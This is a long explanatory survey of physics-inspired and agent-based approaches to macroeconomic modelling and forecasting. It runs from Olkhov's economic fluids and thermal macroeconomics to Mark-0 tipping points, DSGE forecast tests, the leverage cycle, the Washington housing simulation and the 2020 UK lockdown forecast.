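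Every economic total then becomes a fluid spread over this space, so there is an investment fluid, a profit fluid and so on. Olkhov (2017), in *Econophysics of Macro-Finance*, sets each fluid's speed by weighting the agents by size. If a firm with assets of 90 moves one grade a year towards higher risk, and a firm with assets of 10 moves one grade the other way, the asset fluid moves at (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 grades a year. Two equations describe each fluid:

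∂*U*/∂*t* + div(*vU*) = *Q*₁

*U* · [∂*v*/∂*t* + (*v*·∇)*v*] = *Q*₂

The first is the continuity equation again, with div replacing ∂/∂*x* in several dimensions. *Q*₁ is anything that creates or destroys the quantity at a given grade, such as a boom that raises demand for investment. The second is Newton's law in the form density times acceleration equals force. *Q*₂ is anything that speeds up or slows down the drift towards riskier or safer grades.

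In water, *Q*₁ is zero because mass is conserved, and *Q*₂ comes from pressure, viscosity and outside forces such as gravity. Olkhov drops pressure and viscosity, arguing that economic agents don't collide and that one firm's supply doesn't depend on another's. This leaves out competition between suppliers. In this model, each fluid's *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ depend only on other fluids.

In his main example the two fluids are demand for investment (*I*) and the cost of investment (*C*). Demand drifts away from grades where investment is expensive, with a strength β_C that is negative. Cost drifts towards grades where demand is high, with a positive strength β_I. Where one fluid is spreading out, the amount of the other rises, with positive strengths α_C and α_I. Olkhov then disturbs a uniform state slightly. In units where both undisturbed levels equal 1, the disturbance *q* obeys

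∂⁴*q*/∂*t*⁴ − *a* · Δ(∂²*q*/∂*t*²) + *b* · Δ²*q* = 0

with *a* = α_Iβ_C + α_Cβ_I and *b* = β_Cβ_I(α_Iα_C − 1), where Δ is the second derivative along the risk scale. If *a* and *b* are positive and *a*² is greater than 4*b*, the disturbance travels at one of two fixed speeds, much like sound. A rise in investment demand among safe firms would reach risky firms some time later. If *a*² is less than 4*b*, a wave can grow exponentially, and Olkhov suggests that this may be how a crisis develops.

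Which of these happens depends on numbers nobody has measured. With α_I = 0.5, α_C = 1.5, β_C = −1 and β_I = 4, *a* is 5.5 and *b* is 1, so the waves are steady. If β_I is 0.5 instead, *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.125, and the waves can grow without limit. Olkhov also counts up to 200 ways just two fluids might affect each other, and has no evidence for choosing between them.

Olkhov explains business cycles by adding up a wave over all the risk ratings, which gives a national total that rises and falls. In *Econophysics of Business Cycles* (Olkhov 2017), agents move from safe business to risky business and back, and no outside shock is needed to cause the cycle. The early papers let agents deal only with others of nearly the same rating, which excludes the ordinary case of a safe bank lending to a risky firm. *Econophysics Beyond General Equilibrium* (Olkhov 2018) removes this restriction by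 tracking loans from every rating to every other.

Olkhov concedes that his economics, unlike physics, has no conservation laws or "fundamental" equations, and so probably no equilibrium either. This means he has to guess the terms *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, which physicists can fix in advance. He says the data needed to test the theory don't exist, because nobody rates all firms and households. He has made no tested forecast, and without such ratings a forecaster would have no starting state to put into the equations.

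### The equation that economists adopted

Economists did accept one equation of this family. In a real population, households with the same savings don't all move at the same speed, because some lose a job and others get a bonus. The Kolmogorov forward equation, which physicists call the Fokker–Planck equation, adds these random moves to the continuity equation:

∂*g*/∂*t* = −∂(*sg*)/∂*x* + ½ · ∂²(σ²*g*)/∂*x*²

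Here *g* is the density of households at wealth *x*, *s* is their average rate of saving, and σ measures the size of the random gains and losses. The first term on the right moves the density along, as before. The second spreads it out, as ink spreads in still water.

Yves Achdou, Jiequn Han, Jean-Michel Lasry, Pierre-Louis Lions and Benjamin Moll put this equation at the centre of *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics* (2022). In their basic model a household's income jumps at random between a low and a high level, so jumps between two densities replace the spreading term. They solve the model in steps:

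1. Guess an interest rate.
2. Work out how much each household would save at that rate to get the most satisfaction over its lifetime, given the risk of falling to the low income. This gives *s*.
3. Put *s* into the forward equation to find how many households end up at each level of wealth.
4. Add up their savings. If households want to save more than others want to borrow, lower the interest rate and start again.

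Speed in this model depends on what people want and expect, whereas a gas molecule's speed depends on its collisions. Economists who require models to represent decisions explicitly were therefore comfortable with the method. A change in interest rates or taxes changes *s*, which addresses Lucas's objection.

Achdou and colleagues didn't test forecasts, but central banks have tested closely related heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models. These are DSGE models with a changing distribution of wealth, and they usually move in quarterly steps instead of continuous time. In *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, Acharya, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared one with Smets and Wouters's model, which has a single typical household. They re-estimated both models for each of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, using only data up to that quarter, and compared the forecasts with what happened.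 The two models forecast inflation about equally well, but the HANK model was much worse at forecasting consumption growth.

This was disappointing because better modelling of who spends and who saves should improve forecasts of consumption most. Acharya and colleagues suspect a practical cause. Recomputing the model's long-run state takes so much computing that its builders had fixed many parameters by hand, while the rival model could be fitted more freely to the data. Kase and Rigato (2025), in *Beyond averages*, had a better result for the euro area. Their HANK model forecast the main totals almost exactly as well as a matching model with one representative household. The extra detail about households did not improve forecasts of the totals in either test, but it does let a central bank study how a rise in interest rates affects poor and rich households.

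The forward equation is also a standard tool in finance, where *x* might be a share price or an interest rate. In 1887 the physicist Lord Kelvin used waves whose length changes over time to find out whether a ripple in a moving fluid grows or dies away. *Hydrodynamics of Markets* (Lipton, 2024) shows that the same waves solve the forward equation whenever its coefficients vary linearly with *x*, as they do in many models of interest rates and volatile shares. The solution gives the probability of each future value of *x*, from which a bank can calculate what an option or a bond is worth today. Lipton also corrects a mistake in a solution that Kolmogorov published in 1934. The analyst has to choose the random process first, and the book is about pricing and does not forecast growth or inflation.

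### Thermal macroeconomics

All these models need some rule for how agents behave. Nineteenth-century physicists explained steam engines without a rule for molecules, whose existence was still in dispute. In *Thermal Macroeconomics*, Chater and MacKay (2025) try to explain economies in the same way, without a rule for agents. They think Paul Samuelson, who borrowed mathematics from thermodynamics, gave up too early when he wrote that there was "nothing more pathetic" than people forcing analogies between the concepts of physics and economics.

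They use money in place of energy. From a list of axioms about which changes are possible when economies come into contact, they prove that each economy has an entropy, a single number that depends only on how much money and how many goods it contains. Total entropy can never fall. For a simple economy of *N* agents with money *M* and goods *G*, the formula is

*S* = *N* · [η · ln(*M*/*N*) + α · ln(*G*/*N*)]

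where η and α are the strengths of the agents' desire for money and goods. The economy's temperature is *M*/(η*N*), which is high when an extra unit of money is worth little, and the price of a good is α*M*/(η*G*).

Suppose two such economies each have 1,000 agents and 3,000 goods, with η = α = 3. The first has 9,000 units of money and the second 3,000. Their temperatures are 3 and 1, and so are their prices. If money can pass between them but goods can't, it flows from the hotter economy to the colder one until each has 6,000, and both temperatures and both prices equal 2. Total entropy rises by 3,000 · ln(36/27), or about 863. The reverse flow would lower entropy, so it can't happen under the theory.

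For more complicated agents, there may be no formula for entropy. Luo, MacKay and Chater (2026), in *Towards Macroeconomic Analysis Without Microfoundations*, instead measured the entropy of simulated economies. They connected each one to a "meter", a second simulated economy of the simple kind above, and waited until the two settled. They used the meter's average holdings to find the value of money and of each good in the economy under test. They changed the amounts of goods a little, measured again, and added up the changes in entropy along the way. In the economy above, the value of a unit of money is 3.00 when there are 1,000 units and 2.97 when there are 1,010. The entropy gained is the average of the two values times 10, or 29.85, which matches the formula.

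If entropy depends only on the state of the economy, every route to the same state must give the same total change in entropy. Luo and colleagues tested this with agents who wanted only so much of a good, agents who refused to trade outside a price range, and agents who compared their possessions with their neighbours'. In every case the mismatch between routes was only about 7 to 16 parts in a million of the total variation. Some of these economies aren't covered by any proof, so the theory may hold more widely than Chater and MacKay have shown. Most of the measured entropy functions looked very similar, though, which Luo and colleagues say may be partly due to their choice of examples.

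The agents in the basic model also swap money at random, which makes it easy to produce a flow from hot to cold. Luo and colleagues note that agents who care about prices never give money away for nothing, so two economies of such agents would exchange no money if money were the only thing that could cross the border.

Measuring a real economy in this way would require adding or removing money and goods in controlled steps and waiting each time for the economy to settle. Real economies also break at least one of the axioms, since a large economy isn't just a small one scaled up. Neither paper forecasts anything for a real country. The theory so far covers only the exchange of a fixed stock of goods, with no production, so it doesn't apply to GDP growth.

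## Simulated agents, tipping points and the 2008 crisis

Builders of agent-based models have to write down rules for individual behaviour, which Chater and MacKay hope to do without. The American economist Barbara Bergmann had a model of this kind running for the United States by 1974. Forecasters largely ignored these models until the 2008 crisis, which the standard models failed to predict.

### Bergmann's simulated United States

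Bergmann (1974), in *A Microsimulation of the Macroeconomy with Explicitly Represented Money Flows*, simulated about 1,000 workers, six firms, a bank, a financial intermediary, a government and a central bank. Each firm represented a whole industry, such as construction or motor vehicles, and each worker represented tens of thousands of real ones.

The agents followed rules of thumb each week. A firm planned to produce its average past sales plus part of any shortfall in its stock, and cut the plan if it lacked machines or materials. An employed worker wanted a new car if the old one had reached a certain age and the monthly payments would stay below a set share of income. Workers who couldn't cover the down payment saved more. Those who could applied for a bank loan, but sometimes the bank had no money left to lend.

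One piece of code handled every sale in the model. It took cash from the buyer and gave it to the seller, moved the goods the other way, and added the sale to the national accounts. The balance sheets therefore always added up, as in Copeland's accounts. Bergmann also never had to solve the model as a system of equations, because every decision depended only on what had already happened.

She started the simulation in the first quarter of 1967 and ran it for four years without correcting it. When she fed in the actual rate of inflation, simulated gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP) always stayed within $7 billion, or 1%, of the actual figure. When the simulated firms set their own prices, the largest error was $15 billion, about 1.5%, in the third quarter of 1970.

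This result looks better than it is, because Bergmann also fed in actual investment and government spending, which together made up over a third of GNP, and tuned the parameters by hand on the same years. The run was a conditional, in-sample forecast. The model did poorly on inventories, which she didn't feed in. In the last three quarters of 1967, the simulated firms added $2 billion, $4 billion and $4 billion to their stocks, while real firms added $4 billion, $9 billion and $10 billion. Bergmann expected this, because a small error in sales becomes a large error in the change in stocks. She also expected that the number of starting values would make it hard to produce a forecast on time.

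Few modellers followed her in trying to match data from actual quarters. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, observe that most macroeconomic agent-based models before 2015 aimed only to reproduce general patterns, such as the average volatility of output or the share of firms that are very large. Physicists who took up these models during that period mostly wanted to know whether many simple agents could produce behaviour that nobody had put into the rules.

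### Small orders and avalanches

Independent random events in a large economy tend to cancel out. If a million shoppers each decide independently whether to buy something, their total purchases typically vary by only about 0.1%. In 1993 the physicists Per Bak and Kan Chen and the economists José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford described a supply chain in which random events don't cancel out.

Firms in their model stand in rows. Each sells to two customers in the row above and buys from two suppliers in the row below, and the top row sells to the public. A firm can produce only in batches of two units, and each batch uses one unit from each supplier. It ends every period with either nothing or one unit in stock. When an order for one unit arrives, a firm with stock ships it and orders nothing from its suppliers. A firm without stock makes a batch, ships one unit, keeps the other, and orders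 one unit from each of its two suppliers, who respond in the same way.

In the long run about half the firms have a unit in stock. An order therefore has a one-half chance of causing two more, or one more on average. If the average were 0.9, chains would average about ten orders before dying out. At exactly one, chains of all sizes occur, from those that stop at once to those that run through the whole economy. The probability of a chain larger than *s* is proportional to 1/*s*^(1/3), so a chain a thousand times as large is only ten times as rare. Bak had earlier found the same pattern in a simulated sandpile, where one more grain usually does nothing but occasionally starts an avalanche. He called it self-organised criticality because the pile reaches this state without anyone tuning it.

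The avalanches depend on firms producing in batches. If firms could make one unit at a time, each order would pass down the chain without changing size, and the random orders would cancel out in the total, as before. The model shows that small, independent events can cause large swings in production. However, the four authors did not fit it to a country's data, and it does not include wages or unemployment.

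### Mark-0 and its tipping points

A model with jobs and debts has many more parameters, and it is hard to know which of them matter. Physicists have a standard way to find out, which is to chart where a system's behaviour changes. Water has countless molecules but only a few phases, and a chart of temperature against pressure shows where it is ice, liquid or steam. Within each region a small change in temperature makes little difference, but at a boundary it can turn one phase into another. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) drew charts of this kind for simulated economies in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*, and argued that modellers should do so before they try to match any data.

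"Tipping points in macroeconomic agent-based models" starts from Mark I, a model by the Italian economist Domenico Delli Gatti and co-authors in which firms borrow to pay wages and borrow less when interest rates are high. In the paper's version, unemployment stayed low as long as the baseline interest rate was below 2.1%. Just above that rate, production collapsed and nearly everyone lost their job, because expensive credit had made it harder for firms to hire than to fire.

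To study this imbalance directly, Gualdi and colleagues built a simpler model, Mark-0. It follows thousands of firms one by one but treats all households as a single group. Each period, which they compare to a quarter, goes like this:

1. Households set aside a fixed fraction of their savings and wages for shopping and spread it over the firms, with more going to cheaper ones.
2. A firm with more demand than output hires enough people to close a fraction η₊ of the gap. If its price is below average, it also raises the price a little.
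3. A firm with less demand than output fires enough people to close a fraction η₋ of the gap, and lowers its price if that is above average.
4. Profits and losses go into each firm's account, and profitable firms pay a small dividend to households.
5. A firm whose debt reaches Θ times its wage bill goes bankrupt. Either a healthy firm takes over its debt or households lose the money from their savings, so no money appears or vanishes.

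The ratio of hiring speed to firing speed, *R* = η₊/η₋, largely determines whether employment collapses. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each, and each worker makes one unit. Demand then shifts so that one firm could sell 120 units and the other only 80. If η₊ is 0.1 and η₋ is 0.2, the first firm hires two people and the second fires four, so two jobs disappear although total demand hasn't changed. Households then earn and spend less, so more firms face too little demand and fire people too. Below a critical value of *R*, which is never more than 1, this continues until almost nobody has work.

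Of the model's nine behavioural parameters, only *R* and the debt limit Θ make a difference in kind. They divide the chart into four regimes:

| Regime | Hiring speed relative to firing | Debt limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Below the critical value | Any | Nearly everyone becomes unemployed |
| Residual unemployment | Above it | Low | Firms go bankrupt all the time, and unemployment can reach 50% near the critical value |
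| Recurring crises | Above it | Medium | Unemployment is close to zero, with sudden spikes at nearly regular intervals |
| Full employment | Above it | High | Unemployment is low, with small regular cycles |

Gualdi and colleagues had not expected the recurring crises, which occur without any outside shock. When firms hire quickly, they tend to employ too many people and lose money, so their debts grow towards the limit together. When the most indebted firms fail, households lose savings and spend less, which pushes more firms over the limit. After the wave of bankruptcies, most firms start again with money in the bank, and their debts begin to build up. The crises disappear if healthy firms absorb enough of the losses, or if firms pay out more of their money to households. The small cycles in the full-employment regime were nearly the same size with 10,000 firms as with a million, so they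 don't cancel out in a large economy either.

Gualdi and colleagues say that their claims apply to the model and not necessarily to real economies. Nobody has measured where a real country sits on the chart. The simulated economy may also take twenty years or more to settle into its regime, and by then a real economy's laws and technology would have changed. In *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024), the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a co-author of Mark-0, adds that the model's rules are reasonable only while the economy works normally. During a collapse, a government or central bank would change its behaviour. Mark-0 can therefore suggest how a stable economy becomes unstable, but its account of what happens after the tipping point is much less believable.

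Later versions include a central bank that changes interest rates when inflation or employment strays from target. A stronger reaction calms the simulated economy up to a sharp boundary, beyond which it causes large swings in unemployment. Bouchaud points out that this contradicts the usual result from DSGE models, in which the threat of a strong enough reaction rules out such swings. The results differ because agents in the DSGE model understand the threat and act on it in advance, while those in Mark-0 follow rules of thumb.

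### What the standard models missed in 2008

The American recession began in December 2007. A month earlier, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had published a report on the housing market. In *Would a Housing Crash Cause a Recession?*, Labonte (2007) noted that many observers feared it would, but the standard models gave little reason for alarm.

According to a widely repeated story, economists at the Federal Reserve had already used FRB/US, its large aggregate model, to simulate a 20% fall in house prices, and it showed only a mild slowdown. The story most likely goes back to an August 2007 paper on housing and monetary policy by Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve. Mishkin's paper gives one reason to expect a mild result. In FRB/US, a 10% rise in the cost of owning a home, which includes any expected loss on its price, reduces housebuilding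 by 3%, near the bottom of the 2% to 10% range of published estimates for the United States. FRB/US also had no individual banks, so it could not simulate mortgage losses causing a bank to fail. In the real economy, such losses did cause banks to fail, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009.

Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank, said in November 2010 that officials had "felt abandoned by conventional tools" during the crisis, and he named agent-based modelling among the approaches that deserved attention. Farmer and the economist Duncan Foley had argued in Nature in August 2009 that statistical models fail when conditions differ greatly from the past, and that DSGE models assume away the kind of crisis that had just happened. They called for a large effort to simulate whole economies agent by agent, with rules based on surveys and experiments. At the time, no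 agent-based model of a whole economy had a forecasting record to support their case.

### Testing a DSGE model on its own output

A model can miss one crisis and still be useful, since a crisis may be unforecastable. In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, the statisticians McDonald and Shalizi (2022) therefore tested the Smets–Wouters DSGE model in two ways that didn't depend on 2008.

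First they tested whether they could recover the model's parameters from data the model had generated. They fitted the model to real data, used it to generate artificial quarters, and then refitted it to the artificial data. They started each search at the true parameter values and repeated the process 100 times. This is an easy test, because the model is true by construction and the artificial economy's structure never changes. Forecasts improved until the model had about 100 years of data, then levelled off at an error slightly above that of the true parameters. Several parameter estimates were still wrong with 275 years of data. The estimate of how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages was about 93% too low, and the data contained almost no information on how far wages follow past inflation.

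The wrong parameters forecast nearly as well as the right ones, so a user who only wants forecasts might accept them. But economists use the model mainly to study policy, and predicting how people would respond to a wage subsidy requires the correct value of the parameter that was 93% too low.

In their second test, McDonald and Shalizi gave the model its seven data series under the wrong labels, for example hours worked as investment. For each of the 5,039 possible mislabellings, they fitted the model to the same 200 quarters, up to early 2006, and forecast the remaining 51. On one measure of error, 38% of the mislabelled versions forecast better than the correctly labelled one, and on another 51% did. The version that scored best on a third measure used wages as output and output as inflation. They rewrote the description of the Smets–Wouters model to match, so that it described households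 deciding how much inflation to buy.

The result is less one-sided across all the measures. No mislabelled version fitted the first 200 quarters better than the correct one, and only 8% beat it on the third measure, which also scores how much probability the model gave to what happened. The 51 test quarters also contain one very deep recession and a slow recovery. The correctly labelled model reacted late to the recession, underestimated it, and then kept forecasting a strong recovery for a decade, so a mislabelled version could beat it just by forecasting smaller movements. Still, a model that captures the structure of the economy should rarely lose to one that treats wages as output, and this one lost between a third and half of the time on the ordinary measures of error.

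DSGE modellers have several answers to the general criticism. Smets and Wouters reported in 2007 that their model's forecasts could compete with those of a Bayesian VAR. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found in 2010 that such models forecast poorly, but attributed this to good policy. A thermostat that works well removes the predictable changes in a room's temperature and leaves only small random ones, and a good central bank may do the same to inflation. This can explain weak forecasts in the calm decades before 2008, but hardly the failure to forecast the slump and the slow recovery.

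In a second defence, Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt argued in 2018 that modellers had left out financial trouble before the crisis because it didn't seem to have caused the recessions since the Second World War. Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2015 that adding it greatly improves the forecast. They used a pre-crisis type of DSGE model with risky lending and gave it data up to the autumn of 2008, including the jump in interest rates for risky companies. It forecast a sharp contraction and only a modest fall in inflation, which is what followed. But the bank Lehman Brothers had already failed by then, so the model forecast how bad the recession would be, but too late to serve as an early warning.

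The most common defence of DSGE models is that they exist to compare policies, and that forecasting is a side issue. McDonald and Shalizi reply that a model with the right causes in it should forecast well too. Their claim is too strong, because a doctor can know that aspirin lowers a fever without knowing who will be ill next week. But the defence doesn't address the mislabelling test, which compares the model with scrambled versions of itself under the same unpredictable events. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes using the Smets–Wouters model to generate many artificial histories, which help to train a separate forecasting model. This doesn't require the one right set of parameters, because the parameters are drawn from a range that fits the data.

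McDonald and Shalizi also warn that alternatives to DSGE models might do just as badly, and invite supporters of those alternatives to test them. Agent-based models usually have more parameters than the Smets–Wouters model, so the warning applies at least as strongly to them.

### Crashes without outside shocks

Farmer's group built a small model of how the crisis might have come about. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Christoph Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) had shown that banks' own risk controls can create bubbles and crashes, and *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) extended the model. A bank's leverage is its total assets divided by its equity, the part that belongs to its owners. A bank with 60 in assets and 50 in debts has equity of 10 and leverage of 6. If its assets lose 5% of their value, they are worth 57, its equity falls to 7, and its leverage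 rises to about 8. To get back to 6, it must sell 15 of its assets to repay debt. So a bank that keeps its leverage steady sells when prices fall and buys when they rise.

The model has two investors, who trade one risky asset. The fund doesn't borrow. It buys when the price is below what it thinks the asset is worth, and sells when it is above. The bank borrows, and it follows a rule in the spirit of Basel II, the international bank regulations of 2004, which let banks hold more assets when risk looks low. It measures risk by how much the price has moved in the past:

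new σ² = 0.95 · old σ² + 0.05 · (latest price change)²

target leverage = α / √(σ² + σ₀²)

Here σ is the estimated volatility, which the bank updates about every five weeks. Past price changes gradually lose weight in the estimate over roughly two years, as is usual among real banks. The parameter α is the bank's appetite for risk, and σ₀ is a tiny number that stops the target from becoming infinite. With the model's standard α of 0.075, a volatility of 1.25% gives a target leverage of 6.

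In the model the bank keeps 30% of its assets in the risky asset and the rest in cash. Suppose it has equity of 10 and assets of 60, so it holds 18 of the risky asset, and the price falls by 5%. The bank loses 0.9, but the much more important effect is that its volatility estimate rises from 1.25% to about 1.7%, which lowers its target leverage from 6 to about 4.5. To reach the new target it has to sell almost a third of its holding. This pushes the price down further, which raises the volatility estimate again.

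A full cycle runs as follows:

1. After a crash, prices change little. The bank's memory of the crash fades, its volatility estimate falls and its target leverage rises.
2. The bank borrows and buys, so the price climbs slowly. The slow climb looks like low risk, and the bank borrows still more.
3. At high leverage the target becomes very sensitive, and a small rise in estimated volatility forces large sales.
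4. The sales push the price down, and the falling price causes more sales until the price is low enough for the fund to buy heavily.
5. Estimated volatility is now high and leverage low, and the cycle starts again.

When Aymanns and colleagues switched off all random shocks, the crashes continued about 15 years apart, compared with about every 10 years with the shocks on. If the bank is small or cautious, the price settles at its fundamental value. As the bank grows, the cycle appears suddenly at full size, which is another tipping point of the kind found in Mark-0.

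The cycles are also chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically drift apart exponentially fast. The price never quite repeats itself, and the crashes vary in size and timing. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, even with the right equations, because small errors in measuring today's state grow until the forecast is useless. A forecaster can still see that high leverage and low volatility are dangerous.

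The ten-year cycle resembles the years before 2008, but the match is weaker evidence than Farmer's account suggests. He presents the cycle as the result of sensible parameters chosen in advance. The two-year memory did come from banking practice, but Aymanns and colleagues write that they chose the bank's risk appetite and relative size partly to get a period of about ten years and a price that halves in a crash. With those choices, the simulated bank's leverage was about 6, while real banks typically had about 20, which they call a clear weakness of the model.

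An economist from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, objected that the cycle would disappear if the model's bank had rational expectations, because it would foresee the crash. Farmer agrees, but asks whether anyone believes that typical investors understood what was coming in 2007. The objection is correct about the model, but Farmer's answer better explains 2008, because banks did base their risk estimates on past prices.

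The model also implies that regulators could calm the cycle a great deal by making banks adjust their leverage more slowly. In the model, the Basel II rule worked best when banks were small and most of the risk came from outside the banks. When banks were large, a nearly constant limit on leverage did better, because the banks were the main source of price swings.

### The Washington housing market, 1997 to 2010

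The leverage model has two agents and is too simple to match a real market. Farmer and the economists Robert Axtell, John Geanakoplos and Peter Howitt led a team that built a much more detailed simulation, of the Washington DC housing market. Farmer calls it perhaps the first quantitative agent-based model in economics. Bergmann's model came earlier, but the housing model is far closer to real data.

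The model contained 10,000 households in small runs and up to 100,000 in large ones, with incomes and wealth that matched Washington's in 1997. Each month, households moved into and out of the area in line with tax data. Households received their pay, spent some of it, paid their rent or mortgage, and decided whether to buy, sell or refinance. They assumed that recent price trends would continue for a while, which surveys suggest real buyers do. Banks decided who got a loan and on what terms. Sellers asked for a little more than similar houses had sold for and lowered the price every month or so until somebody bought or they gave up, a pattern the team found in estate agents' records.

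House prices therefore didn't balance supply and demand, although a DSGE model would normally assume that they do. In both the simulation and reality, there were at times more than ten times as many buyers as sellers during the bubble, and the reverse afterwards. Prices respond slowly under such conditions.

With this many parameters, the team could have matched almost any price history, so it used detailed records to set each part of the model separately, without looking at the series it wanted to reproduce. For example, it based housing budgets on census data about household spending, and sellers' behavior on property listings. The team then ran the model from 1997 to 2010 without correcting it and compared nine features of the simulated market with the real ones.

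The simulation produced a bubble and a crash of roughly the right size, but the bubble peaked too early and prices rose somewhat too high. Simulated home ownership was around 60%, when the real rate was between 65% and 70%. The team also had poor data on rents, so the simulated rental market was less accurate than the rest of the simulation.

This was not a 13-year forecast, however, because the team used data that a forecaster in 1997 would not have had. It fed in the actual interest rates and the number of people moving in and out. It also had records of nearly every mortgage in Washington, and each year it adjusted the simulated banks to match the real loans and lending criteria. The team also knew there had been a bubble when it chose which mechanisms to include, and setting parameters from separate records doesn't remove that advantage.

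Because the lending terms were inputs to the model, the team could change them. When they held interest rates at their high 1997 level, the simulated bubble was smaller. When they kept the banks to their 1997 lending rules, under which most loans had fixed rates and down payments of at least 20%, the bubble almost disappeared. The team concluded that looser lending did more to cause the bubble than low interest rates did. Farmer says this was not well established when they built the model.

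The experiment is limited because lending rules may depend on house prices. A bank that expects prices to rise also expects to lose less when a borrower defaults, so the bubble may have caused some of the looser lending. The model could not show how much, because its banks followed the historical record regardless of simulated prices. A forecaster would need simulated banks that set their own terms, and nobody had shown that such a model could predict when lending would loosen.

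The Bank of England worked with members of the model's team on a simpler version for Britain, and many European central banks now use models of this type. Central banks set the lending limits themselves, so they can run a model with a proposed limit and compare the results with a run under the existing rules.

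## Forecasting the 2020 lockdowns through supply chains

In the spring of 2020, governments closed restaurants, shops and some factories to slow the spread of Covid-19. Unlike before the housing crash, forecasters knew where the shock came from and had to estimate how far output would fall. A group at Oxford that included Farmer did this for the United Kingdom with a model of 55 industries that buy from one another. Its forecast for the second quarter missed the official figure by 0.6 percentage points.

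The shock was larger and more sudden than anything in the data forecasters use to fit a VAR. It also reduced supply in some industries and demand in others, and an aggregate model can't represent these differences. For example, an economy with two industries of equal size could lose 20% of its workers and 20% of its demand in different ways. If the first industry loses 40% of its workers and 40% of its customers, its output falls by 40% and total output falls by 20%. If the first industry loses the workers and the second loses the customers, both shrink by 40%, and so does total output.

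### The first shocks

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020), in *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, first estimated how much labour each industry would lose:

lost labour = (1 − share who can work from home) × (1 − share whose work is essential)

If 40% of an industry's staff can work from home and half do essential work, it loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of its labour. The forecasters used O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, to work out who could work from home. They had no British list of essential industries, so they used the Italian government's. By this method, hotels and restaurants lost 61% of their labour and construction lost 36%, while finance lost none.

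The researchers based their estimates of lost demand on a 2006 US Congressional Budget Office study of a hypothetical flu pandemic. In that scenario, household demand fell by 80% for hotels and restaurants and by 67% for transport, but did not fall for electricity and water. The researchers assumed that households would save half of the money they no longer spent and spend the other half on something else, and that investment and exports would fall by 15%.

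### Which inputs an industry can do without

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. The steel industry, for example, buys iron and energy, but also restaurant meals, presumably for its canteens. Leontief production, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, is the strictest way to turn such a table into a model. Every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and the scarcest input limits its output. If restaurants serve half as many meals, steel output eventually halves too. Linear production is the opposite extreme. Any input can replace any other, so a steelworks could make up for missing iron with more restaurant meals.

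Pichler and colleagues introduced partly binding Leontief production, a rule between the two that applies the fixed recipe only to the inputs an industry can't do without. At their request, analysts at the data company IHS Markit assessed whether each industry could continue producing if it went without a given input for two months. They rated about 15% of the possible links between industries as critical and another 10% as important but not critical. Nearly 60% of industries could not run without electricity and gas. Only one analyst rated each industry, with two exceptions.

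The modellers then had to decide how a shortage of an "important" input affects output. They could treat the input as critical, ignore the shortage, or halve its effect, so that losing half of the input cuts output by a quarter. They ignored such shortages in the May 2020 forecast because this seemed to best fit early employment figures from Washington state.

### A day in the model

The model starts from a steady state, applies all the shocks on 23 March 2020, when the British lockdown began, and then moves forward one day at a time:

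1. Each industry hires or fires, depending on whether it had too few or too many workers the day before.
2. Households decide what to buy, and industries order inputs from one another.
3. Each industry makes as much as its customers want, unless it lacks workers or essential inputs.
4. An industry that can't fill all its orders fills the same fraction of each.
5. Industries update their stocks and pay their workers.

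Three rules determine most of what happens:

output = the smallest of what the workers can make, what the stocks of essential inputs allow, and what customers order

tomorrow's stock = today's stock + deliveries − use

order = the amount needed to meet yesterday's demand + (target stock − actual stock) / 10

The second rule is the same inflow-minus-outflow rule that governed the tanks in Phillips's machine.

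Suppose a plant makes 100 pumps a day, each with one bearing, and holds 1,000 bearings, enough for ten days. Its supplier then halves deliveries to 50 a day. The plant keeps making 100 pumps a day, so its stock falls by 50 bearings a day. It runs at full speed for 19 days, starts the twentieth with only 50 bearings, and makes 50 pumps a day from then on. Because the stock delays the drop in output, a forecaster who looked at the plant's output in the second week would have seen nothing wrong.

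The effects now spread to the plant's customers and suppliers. Customers receive half as many pumps and start to use up their stocks. The plant also uses half as much steel, so steel piles up in its yard and its orders fall to about two thirds of normal after ten days and eventually to half. The steelmaker loses business even though it never lacked workers or inputs.

The plant needs only half of its 150 workers, and each day it lays off a fifteenth of the remaining surplus, starting with five on the first day. After a month, about 65 have gone. If bearings become plentiful again then, the plant can't return to 100 pumps immediately, because it fills only a thirtieth of its vacancies each day, which is about two workers at first. Laid-off workers receive 80% of their old pay, as under the British furlough scheme, and households gradually cut their spending as incomes fall.

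The direct loss of labour alone would have cut gross output (the value of everything industries sell, including sales to one another) by 17%. With the knock-on effects of shortages, lost orders and lower spending, the simulated fall was almost 27%.

### The forecast of May 2020

Pichler and colleagues released their results on 21 May 2020, just over halfway through the second quarter. In their central scenario, which assumed a reopening close to the one the government chose, UK GDP that quarter was 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. In August the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the fall at 22.1%.

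Other forecasts from the same month were further off. The Bank of England published an illustrative scenario with a fall of about 30%. The median forecast among institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6% from the first quarter, which was already 2% below the end of 2019. This implies a fall of about 18% from the end of 2019, the baseline for the other forecasts.

The forecast's error of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than the usual revisions to the ONS's own figures, which are about one point. The error came from a mistake in the model's inputs. Most of the property industry's output is the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which a lockdown doesn't affect. The modellers meant to allow for this by cutting the industry's labour by 15%, but they cut it by 4.7%. With the intended figure, the forecast would have been 22.1%, the same as the measured fall.

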